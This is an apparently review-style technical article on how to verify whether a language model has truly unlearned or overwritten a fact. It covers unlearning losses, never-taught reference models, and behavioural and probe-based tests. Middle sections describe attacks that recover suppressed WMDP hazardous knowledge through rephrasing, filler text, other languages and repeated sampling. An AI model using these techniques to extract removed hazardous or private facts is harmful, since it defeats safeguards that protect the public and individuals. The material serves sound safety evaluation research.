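# Verifying that a language model has lost or replaced a fact, and how knowledge of facts varies across models

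## What a stored fact is, and what removing or replacing it means

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until those probabilities fit a huge collection of documents. In the process, the parameters come to hold facts, so a model can complete a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle" without looking anything up. Sometimes a developer wants to remove a fact, for example because a private person has invoked a legal right to erasure or because the fact could help someone build a weapon. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen facts while keeping the rest. Knowledge editing, or overwriting, is a change meant to replace an old fact with a new one.

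A model that no longer states a fact may still store it. Verification is the attempt to find out whether it does, and the model's answers alone are often not enough to tell. Verification also requires knowing what the model stored beforehand, which varies with the model's size and training history.

### A fact as a probability

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In the example above, these are the Space Needle, "is located in the city of" and Seattle. They prompt the model with the subject and relation, and measure the probability it gives the object as the next word. Judged by its outputs, a model has stored a fact if it gives the right object a high probability and still does when the prompt is reworded.

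Real facts are hard to use in tests because nobody knows exactly which documents a model learned them from. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, avoided this problem by inventing 156 people and assigning each a birth city from a list of twelve. Suppose one of them is Ilsa Corven, born in Lisbon. No document outside the experiment mentions her, so a model can learn her city only from sentences the experimenter supplies, such as "Ilsa Corven was born in the city of Lisbon". A model that has never seen those sentences and has to pick one of the twelve cities has a 1/12 chance of being right, or about 8.3 percent, so it should get about four right out of 48 such people.

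That figure applies only to the ranking of the twelve cities. The probability of "Lisbon" among all the words the model could produce is far smaller, and researchers usually report its natural logarithm, in units called nats. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, Kaleem measured an average of −9.0 nats for the correct city when the model had never learned about the people. That is about one chance in 8,000. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a newer model with 596 million parameters, the average was −11.4 nats, nearer one in 90,000. So a model that never learned a fact still has a characteristic, nonzero score on each scale.

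### Where the parameters hold it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately. The feed-forward parts make up about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that each one works like a lookup table with soft matching:

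$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

Here x is the internal state at one position, a long vector of numbers. Each row of K is a "key", a pattern to compare with x, and the function f typically sets negative matches to zero. Each row of V is a "value", which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how well its key matched. The 16-layer model in their experiments had 4,096 such pairs per layer, and a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of them. In at least 68 percent of examples, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual pair. Ilsa's city is therefore unlikely to be stored in a single pair that a developer could erase.

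Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to look for the layers that matter in recalling a fact. They ran a model on a factual prompt and saved its internal states, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved state to see how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last piece of the subject's name raised it by 8.7 points. Feed-forward contributions at that position accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6.

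On this evidence, the middle feed-forward layers play a large part in recalling a fact. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats that as established, while the survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) presents it as one of several hypotheses, others of which emphasise individual neurons or attention heads. Even if it is right, a local change is hard to judge. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any one of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well, in which case a clean result at one layer is weak evidence about its neighbours. Unrelated facts may also share keys, so changing what the model stores about Ilsa could disturb what it stores about other people.

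A model may also be able to infer a removed fact from other facts. Suppose it has learned that Ilsa was born in Lisbon, that her brother was born there, and that they were born in the same city. If the first fact is removed, the model can still infer it from the other two. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues that most unlearning methods leave such inferences possible because they treat facts in isolation. Kaleem's invented people are an easy test because each has only one fact, which the model can't infer from others. It is also unclear how much a request to forget a fact should cover. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France.

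### Three changes behind one answer

Suppose a model stores the fact that Ilsa was born in Lisbon. A developer alters the model, asks for her birthplace again, and gets "Oslo". The change may be removal, where the model no longer stores the fact, as if it had never been trained on it, and Oslo is a guess. It may be suppression, where the model still stores Lisbon but does not output it because training has made other answers more likely. Or the developer may have overwritten the fact, with Oslo as the intended new object. Asking about Ilsa in many different ways can expose an overwritten fact, since Oslo should keep coming up. This is much less useful for distinguishing removal from suppression, because both can leave a model scoring at or near chance.

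This kind of suppression is easy to produce on purpose. Kaleem took models that had learned the invented people and trained only their upper layers so that the models would stop giving the cities. In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, Kaleem trained only the last layer in one version and the last three in another. Below the trained layers, the internal states stayed identical to the original model's for every input, so whatever encoded Ilsa's city there was still in place. Yet these models gave the cities about as rarely as a model that had never learned the people.

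*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the same point in terms of information. Training can make the final stage of a model, the decoder, so insensitive to a fact that the output contains almost no information about it. But how much information the internal states carry depends on the rest of the network, so changing only the decoder cannot remove the fact. Unlearning methods that update the whole network may change the internal states too, so whether they remove the fact has to be measured. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also distinguishes a state in which the internal trace has weakened but not disappeared, so removal and suppression may be better thought of as two ends of a range.

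"Overwriting" describes what the developer intended, which may differ from what happened in the model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that editing aims for a predefined new answer, which unlearning doesn't require. A model edited to output "Oslo" instead of "Lisbon" may still store the old association. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for that association.

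### How the main unlearning methods work

An unlearning method starts from two collections of examples: a forget set, which contains the facts to be removed, and a retain set, which contains the facts to be kept. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard benchmark with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions and answers about each, in which a model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The benchmark supplies the forget set, but in practice someone has to assemble it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) studied requests to stop a model reproducing a song or a book, where the requester cannot know which passages in a trillion-word corpus support the behaviour. Forget sets built by plain text matching often gave weak suppression. A selection procedure that took the evaluation into account suppressed the text almost completely, but it also damaged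 content nobody had asked to remove.

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to raise the probability π_θ(y|x) of the correct answer y to a prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimising

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{forget}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

where the expectation is an average over the forget set. In the running example, each step pushes "Lisbon" further down after Ilsa's name. The trouble is that a log-probability has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that the push keeps a constant strength even after the answer's probability has fallen to almost nothing. The parameters go on drifting, and in their experiments on language models the output soon turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

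Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. If L(F) and L(R) are the usual prediction losses on the forget and retain sets, the method minimises

$$L_{diff} = -L(F) + L(R)$$

Maini and colleagues draw one retain example for every forget example. The second term, computed on the retain examples, protects what the model knows about everyone else. The first term is still gradient ascent on the forget examples, so it sets no lower limit on the probability of "Lisbon".

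Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, π_ref:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{forget}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, with a strength of 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The strength is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and fades towards zero as r shrinks, which is why NPO drifts much more slowly than gradient ascent. The setting β controls how soon the fading begins, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

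The push can fade late. Kaleem used β = 0.1. Suppose a trained GPT-2 Small gives Lisbon a probability near 1. When the log-probability has dropped to −9 nats, the level of a model never trained on Ilsa, the push is still at about 58 percent of its initial strength, and nothing in the loss makes training stop there.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on internal states and leaves the output probabilities to follow. The method comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, whose subject was hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

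$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{forget}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{retain}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{ref}(x)\|^2$$

Here h is the model's internal state at one chosen layer, u is a random direction fixed in advance, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the state for any forget-set text towards the same meaningless target. The second keeps the state for retain-set text where the original model had it. After training, the layers above receive nearly the same input for Ilsa as for anyone else in the forget set. Dang and colleagues show that the model then becomes less confident in its next word, so it produces wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well at middle and late layers, where the internal state can be longer than the fixed c allows for. Kaleem's version changes only three layers just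 below the chosen one, so any information about Ilsa in the layers beneath those stays as it was.

Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of an answer's likelihood, and RMU as obfuscation of the internal state. The losses support this classification, since none of the four includes a measure of distance from a model that never had the fact. These methods could still remove a fact as a by-product. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient ascent may bring a model closer to one that never had the fact before pushing it past that point. On the TOFU benchmark, their NPO variants balanced matching a model trained without the forget set against keeping other abilities better than earlier methods did. But knowing when a model has reached that point requires a model that never had the fact for comparison.

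### The never-taught reference

That model is the never-taught reference, which is trained in the same way but on D without F, where D is the training data and F is the forget set. Some papers call it the oracle, the retrained model or the retain model. Removal means making the altered model at least approximately indistinguishable from this reference. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this goal.

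The reference matters because a model that was never taught a fact can still guess it, so zero is the wrong target score. Kaleem's never-taught models guessed the right city for 2 to 6 percent of the people in the forget set, so a model that never named it would differ from them. Yoon and colleagues observe a similar problem with free-form answers. A retrained model may infer a partly correct answer, while a model that refuses every question gets a better forgetting score but resembles the reference less.

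The reference for Ilsa is easy to make. Kaleem started again from the base model, which had not been trained on Ilsa, and repeated the short training with 540 of the 972 records, leaving out everything about the forget-set people. Training GPT-2 Small this way needed only an ordinary processor. A reference is much harder to make for a fact that a large model learned in its original training. Repeating that training costs too much, and Qiu and colleagues add that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary data. Often nobody can list the records to leave out, because the fact may have come from documents no one has identified. Two retrained models would also differ from each other by chance.

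Without the reference, researchers use substitutes. The original model shows what was there before the change, but not what its absence should look like. Invented people whom no model was taught about, such as the 48 Kaleem kept aside as controls, show a kind of absence, but they are imperfect substitutes for a famous person or a well-documented event. For large models, Qiu and colleagues use a looser goal, which is that the model should no longer have memorised the forget set and should preserve everything else. Whether a model in which the information is only suppressed meets that goal depends on how the examiner tests for memorisation.

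### Three levels of access

The tests an examiner can run depend on how much of the model they can see. An examiner with access only to text sends questions and reads replies, as any chatbot user does. One wrong answer about Ilsa means little, since a guess is wrong eleven times in twelve, so the examiner has to ask about many people and compare the total with chance. Repeated sampling helps only with fairly likely answers. At −9 nats, "Lisbon" would turn up about once in 8,000 tries, and the examiner could not practically draw enough samples to distinguish that level from −30.

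Output probabilities show the difference directly. Some providers return them with the text, and Li and colleagues assume that a user of a model's programming interface (its API) sees output words and their scores but no internal states. With this access, Kaleem could compare the correct city's probability in each altered model with its probability in the reference model, which was never taught the fact. The average probability was far lower in all the unlearned models, a sign that training had pushed it below what it would be if they had never learned the answer. The comparison requires the reference model but not the altered model's weights.

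An examiner with full weights, meaning all of a model's parameters, can read internal states at every layer and train the model further to see whether the fact comes back. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters are available for download. Normally only the developer can do it with a closed API model, which outsiders reach only by sending requests. Some providers let customers train a model further without seeing its parameters.

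The level of access to a model also limits what we can conclude from a result. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, suppression holds only against people who can only query the model under ordinary conditions, whereas true removal should hold even against someone with the weights. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that when only the provider has the weights, it can choose which test results to publish and so make an incomplete deletion look complete.

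## Tests that question the model

A behavioural test uses only what a model returns in response to questions, so an examiner can run one on any model, including a closed API model. The examiner chooses the questions, how the model selects its words, and how to score the replies. Each choice affects the result, so a model can seem to have forgotten a fact in one test and still produce it in another.

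### What the tests score

The simplest test is a direct question, such as "Where was Ilsa Corven born?" Most researchers use greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next word at every step, and then check whether the reply contains "Lisbon". A wrong reply is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact, partly because even an unmodified model can fail a direct question about a fact it stores. Maini and colleagues warn that unlearning may change the replies only for questions worded in a particular way, so it helps to paraphrase the question.

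When the correct answer is a sentence, a common way to score the model's reply is ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the correct answer share in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Ilsa Corven was born in the city of Lisbon" and the model replies "Ilsa Corven was born in the city of Oslo", eight of the nine words match, so the score is 0.89 even though the city is wrong. A model that doesn't know the facts can also score well above zero, because its replies share words with the full-sentence answers. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU's questions before Maini and colleagues trained it on the fictitious authors, and 0.98 afterwards.

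An entailment score avoids this problem by using a second model to judge whether the reply implies the correct answer. The Oslo reply would score 0. Some researchers use a large chat model for this instead.

An examiner with access to output probabilities can measure the probability of the correct answer directly, usually adjusting for its length, instead of having the model reply. This can show that the old answer is still as probable as before, even though the model now answers wrongly under greedy decoding. Multiple-choice tests, such as the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, list four options, and the model picks one by letter. A model with no knowledge of the subject should get about 25 percent right.

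Maini and colleagues' truth ratio compares the correct answer with wrong ones:

$$R_{truth} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in A} P(\hat{a}|q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}|q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here q is the question, ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, A is a set of five wrong answers in the same format, and the exponents adjust for length. For a question about the genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro, ã ends in "Historical Fiction" and one of the wrong answers ends in "Romance". The formula uses a paraphrase because training on one exact wording may inflate that wording's probability. A ratio well below 1 means the model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, and a ratio near 1 means the probabilities are similar.

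### Forget quality

Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the altered model with those of the never-taught reference. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget-set question in both models and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two sets of ratios. The test measures the largest gap, D, between their cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A high p-value means that the test does not distinguish the models, which counts as good forgetting.

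The four methods Maini and colleagues tried did poorly. None reached a p-value of 0.05 when the task was to forget two of the 200 authors, even after ten passes through the data. With larger forget sets, some models reached high p-values, but by then they had lost so much else that they were unusable.

A small test is also easier to pass. Two authors give 40 questions, so each side has 40 values, and D must exceed about 0.30 before p drops below 0.05. With twenty authors and 400 questions, the threshold is about 0.10. The same difference between two models could therefore pass the smaller test and fail the larger one.

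Forget quality can also rise while the model's answers stay the same. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, report it as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0. Gradient ascent on 1 percent of TOFU raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited the answers it was meant to forget word for word. When they used the original wording of the answers instead of the paraphrases, the score was −31.05. Even −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model clearly failed the test, and it would be a mistake to read the improvement as partial forgetting.

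Cho and colleagues propose a measure, FADE, that has no fixed answers. Both models write replies to each question c, 100 in practice, and the examiner compares the probabilities that the two models assign to them:

$$FADE = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{ref}}\left[\log\frac{p_{ref}(x|c)}{p_{unl}(x|c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{unl}}\left[\log\frac{p_{unl}(x|c)}{p_{ref}(x|c)}\right]$$

Here p_ref is the probability given by the reference model, which was never taught the fact, and p_unl is the probability given by the altered model. The measure is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. On TOFU and a similar benchmark for image generators, many methods with near-perfect conventional scores left the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning.

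### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a model gets none of n questions right. If its true rate of correct answers is p and the questions are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost 3. A clean result on 100 questions is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300 questions. Thirty paraphrases of one question about Ilsa don't count as thirty independent questions, because a model that fails one will probably fail the others.

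A small test may also fail to show whether a model that gets no answers right is scoring lower than an ignorant model would. If a model guesses at random among twelve cities, its chance of getting none right for 48 people is (11/12)^48, or about 1.5 percent. But Kaleem's never-taught models got only 2 to 6 percent right, and at those rates the chance of getting none right is between 5 and 38 percent, so a score of zero does not rule out ordinary ignorance.

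The 3/n limit applies only to the kind of question the examiner asked. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes two risks. The average risk is the average amount of the target that the altered model reveals over a standard set of questions. The worst-case risk is the highest such average over any set of questions within the scope of the request. A clean result on n randomly drawn standard questions limits the average risk to about 3/n, but it doesn't limit the worst-case risk, because a kind of question that the examiner left out might draw out the target every time.

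Asking a question only once can also miss a fact the model still holds. Deployed chatbots usually draw their words at random according to the model's probabilities, so their replies to the same question vary. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of containing the fact, the chance that at least one of 100 replies contains it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, would hide this because it gives the same reply all 100 times. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that seemed to have forgotten under greedy decoding, but the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

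Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the effect of repetition on TOFU. Their leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. With a yes-or-no entailment score, that is the chance that at least one of the k replies gives the answer away. They drew n = 200 replies per question. If c of them contained the answer, the estimate for that question is the share of all possible groups of k replies that include at least one of the c:

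$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The table gives the averages for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when the model samples from its full range of words.

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Never-taught reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO (an NPO variant) | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
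| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the reference model, which was never taught the answers, still produced 62 percent of them in 128 tries, presumably by luck. NPO's raw score of 0.745 at 128 replies is therefore only 0.12 above the reference. RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, stays far below the reference. That is good if the aim is to prevent any leak, but it is poor evidence of removal, because a model that had simply lost the answers would produce many more of them by luck.

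An average leak rate is also a poor guide to how often any one fact leaks. If every question leaked at NPO's average of 0.206 per reply, eight replies would reveal 84 percent of the answers. The measured figure was 48 percent, so some questions must leak often and others hardly at all. Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. It barely grew with the number of replies when the model sampled only from its most probable words.

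### Multiple choice, open answers and collapsed output

A model may answer a multiple-choice question wrongly because it has lost the fact or because it can no longer write a sentence. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared multiple-choice and open-question tests across twelve unlearning methods. They applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 125 training steps, with biosecurity texts as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then asked each model the WMDP questions both with the four options and as open questions, and gave the open answers an entailment score.

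NPO and RMU, described in the previous section, both brought multiple-choice accuracy close to chance, at 28 and 27 percent. NPO pushed the scores of all four letters down to similarly low values, while RMU mostly changed their order. The model's entailment score fell from 0.70 before unlearning to 0.02 with NPO and 0.16 with RMU, so NPO removed more by the open-ended test. But in the sample replies that Fan and colleagues print, NPO's open answer is one meaningless string repeated, and RMU's is a sentence that doesn't answer the question. NPO also did substantially worse than RMU on open-ended tests of general ability, which suggests that its low entailment score partly reflects damage to the model's writing.

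The remaining methods varied widely. Four scored 0.00, including two versions of NPO designed to resist attack. ELM, which trains a model to answer like a novice in the subject, kept the most, at 0.38. DPO, which trains a model to prefer refusals, scored 0.24. Two other judges, a larger entailment model and a chat model, produced much the same pattern, so it does not depend on one judge. The study has no reference model that was never taught the hazardous knowledge, because Llama learned it in its original training. The score of a Llama model without that knowledge is therefore unknown, and it might not be zero.

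*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways the standard metrics can go wrong, with examples from Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU's largest forget set. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always" to the end of the reply. Its probability, ROUGE-L and truth-ratio scores were all 0.00, which counts as perfect unlearning on the paper's scale. After NPO, the model answered a question about the language an author writes in with "She mainly writes in English." This was the correct answer in new words, but ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06. Each failure is illustrated by a single example. A plausible explanation for the second is that a model's probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of one sentence raises the probability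 of others, most likely those with the same meaning.

A model that was never taught a fact may still give a plausible answer. When Reisizadeh and colleagues asked such a model for the name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv in 1930, it wrongly answered "Amos Golan". Comparing an altered model with a never-taught one can therefore expose a collapse that would look like perfect forgetting if the altered model were judged alone. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) report that gradient ascent reduced general ability to zero in three models. Forget quality, which measures how closely an altered model matches a never-taught one, was also nearly zero, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁷.

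The comparison isn't enough on its own, because Maini and colleagues saw high forget quality in some badly damaged models. They therefore also measure what the model has kept. Their utility score is the harmonic mean of nine results on retained authors, real authors and world facts, so it drops close to zero if any of them does.

### Rephrased and padded questions

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording of a question matters, using eight unlearning methods and WMDP's biology questions. They rewrote the questions as conversations and as poems, translated them, removed the technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front of them.

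The original Zephyr-7B model got 66.5 percent right. After unlearning with ELM, it got about 30 percent on the unmodified questions, but adding one kind of filler raised that to 57.3 percent, recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Jang and colleagues saw no comparable gain for the other seven methods. RMU also scored about 30 percent on the unmodified questions, so a test using only those would have rated ELM and RMU about equally. Fan and colleagues searched for adversarial prompts automatically and likewise found that ELM had almost no resistance to them.

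The two scores of 30 percent also arose differently. About 90 percent of ELM's replies were a single letter, as the test required, but most of those letters were wrong. RMU gave a single letter only 40 percent of the time, and about 40 percent of those letters were right. Jang and colleagues credited every unreadable reply with the chance rate of 25 percent, so RMU's total is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 31 percent. Nearly half of RMU's multiple-choice score therefore comes from this assumed credit. To check whether the unreadable replies concealed knowledge, Jang and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the four letters directly. The results closely tracked those from the written replies, which suggests that the formatting failures hid little knowledge.

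Some of the resistance to rephrasing may come from damage to the model. TAR, gradient difference and two other methods resisted every rewording, but their models had also lost general knowledge. RMU and two others resisted every rewording without that loss.

Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on versions of Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 and found that unlearning was similarly effective in all three. ELM was vulnerable in each. Zephyr-7B is a further-trained Mistral-7B, so the comparison covers only two training lineages.

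### Questions in another language

Lizzo and Heck argue that testing in one language overstates forgetting. They used a translation of TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers had checked 400 items per language and approved at least 93 percent. Lizzo and Heck unlearned 20 authors from Llama 3 in one language, tested it in the others, and counted a forget-quality p-value above 0.1 as a pass.

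After unlearning in English, the model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi worked in Hindi but did not carry over consistently to the other languages. The method, UNLEARN, removes a part of the model's weights associated with the target facts. Removing the part shared by all the languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language. This suggests that the failures come at least partly from how the model stores the facts, not just from poor translation.

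A failed test in this study means that, when asked in Hindi, the model differs from a reference model that was never taught the fact. It doesn't show how often the model would state the fact. The main result also covers only one unlearning method and invented facts that the model learned in a short extra round of training. Still, one case in which a change of script reverses the verdict is enough to show that a pass in English supports only a claim about English questions.

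### The SVELA contest

SVELA tested verification methods. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2026), in *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*, invented 800 actors in Italian, Spanish, French and German, each with 20 facts. They trained 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models on some of the actors and then applied one of five unlearning methods. Entrants had to classify each actor as retained, forgotten or never seen. In a harder task, they had to classify individual facts in the same way. They did not know which unlearning method the organisers had used, and they submitted code for the organisers to run on hidden models. Eight teams registered, and four described their systems.

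For each class, the organisers computed an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the "forgotten" class, precision is the share of a method's "forgotten" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the forgotten items that the method finds. The final score, macro-F1, is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores. The best score was 0.356 for whole actors, on the larger models, and 0.335 for single facts.

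These scores are hardly better than guessing. Of the items, 64 percent were retained, 16 percent forgotten and 20 percent never seen. Assigning labels at random in those proportions would give each class a precision, recall and F1 equal to its share of the items, for an average F1 of 0.33. The best entry's F1 scores for whole actors were 0.67, 0.18 and 0.22, each within about 0.03 of the class's share. Another team, Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026), in *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, correctly identified only 6 percent of the forgotten actors in the 1-billion-parameter models, and only 14 percent of its "forgotten" labels were correct.

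Savelli and colleagues attribute the difficulty to unlearning, which makes forgotten facts look like facts the model never saw. Yassine and colleagues likewise suggest that the unlearning had worked. That may explain part of the difficulty, but not the weak results on retained facts, which the models should still have known. The entrants' methods received the questions without the correct answers, so they could not check whether a reply was right, as an examiner who knows that Ilsa was born in Lisbon could.

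The contest's results also don't show how well questioning alone can do, because most of the entries read the model's internal states. The next section describes an experiment with known answers, which shows more directly that you cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether a fact is suppressed or absent.

### When the output is all that matters

Most of these objections concern inferring what a model stores from what it outputs. A company that only wants its chatbot to stop giving out someone's phone number may not need that inference. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, presents suppression as a pragmatic choice, since true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters and may harm its other abilities. Yoon and colleagues would not call suppression unlearning, but they accept it as a separate goal that researchers should assess by its own criteria.

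Output tests are necessary even after a successful removal. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model retrained without a particular phone number could still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A user could also put details about a person in the prompt, and the model might infer from them something sensitive that was never in its training data. Inspecting the training records or the parameters would not rule out either case.

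Behavioural tests can suffice when the goal concerns outputs alone, provided that people can reach the model only through the interface that the examiner tested, with the same filters and sampling settings. The questions must also cover the languages and phrasings that people will use, including those of users who are trying to get the fact out. If the developer releases the weights or lets customers train the model further, the result no longer covers what people can do with the model. Legal duties can also go beyond outputs. Bogen and colleagues expect suppression to satisfy some laws, but probably not one that explicitly requires removing training data.

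Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, argue that tests should need only queries, because outsiders often have no other access to a model. They warn that passing every test does not prove that nothing leaks. Their experiments used small models trained on tables of data. In one, they retrained a heart-disease model without its data on smoking, and by two standard measures smoking no longer had much influence. Further tests showed that smoking still affected the predictions through blood pressure and body mass index.

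The acceptable rate of leaks also depends on how many people use the model. If 3,000 independent test replies contain no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a popular service that answers a million similar questions would produce about 1,000 leaks.

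## Tests that look inside the model

An examiner with a model's full weights can give it a prompt about Ilsa Corven, save the internal state at any layer, and look for her birthplace there. The two usual tools are the linear probe, a simple classifier that the examiner trains on internal states, and the logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to the internal state at an earlier layer. Either can find a fact that no longer appears in the model's answers. But a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't store the fact, and both tools can miss a fact that is there, so it helps to try them first on models whose stored facts the examiner already knows.

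### How a linear probe works

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether an altered GPT-2 Small still stores Ilsa's birthplace. They give it the prompt "Ilsa Corven was born in the city of" and save the internal state at the last word, at one chosen layer. In this model the state is a vector h of 768 numbers. They do the same for many other people and label each vector with that person's city. They then fit a classifier that turns a vector into a probability for each of the twelve cities:

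$$p(\text{city} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

W is a 12 × 768 table of weights, b is a list of twelve numbers, and the softmax function converts the twelve scores into probabilities. Fitting changes W and b but not the language model. The examiner then applies the classifier to Ilsa's vector and checks whether Lisbon gets the highest probability.

A probe fitted on other people should predict Ilsa's birthplace correctly only if the model represents "born in Lisbon" in much the same way for everyone born there. The examiner has to keep every prompt about Ilsa out of the fitting. Kaleem's training data has six sentence patterns for each person, and a probe fitted on five of Ilsa's could learn to associate her name with the label the examiner supplied. Kaleem therefore divided the people into four groups and scored each group with probes fitted on the other three.

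If a probe succeeds under these conditions, the city is present at that layer in a form that a weighted sum can read. A failure is much weaker evidence that the city is absent. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) describes a training procedure that lowered probe accuracy at layer 20 from 93.3 percent to 6.7 percent, the chance level for that task. The paper cautions that the facts may persist in other layers or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

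### Why a probe needs controls

A probe is also a trained model, so some of its accuracy may come from what it learned during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the probes again. ELMo cannot have encoded these arbitrary tags, so the probes could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

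A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tagging task and 71.2 percent on the one with random tags. A more powerful probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Its 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo because it did nearly as well on the random tags.

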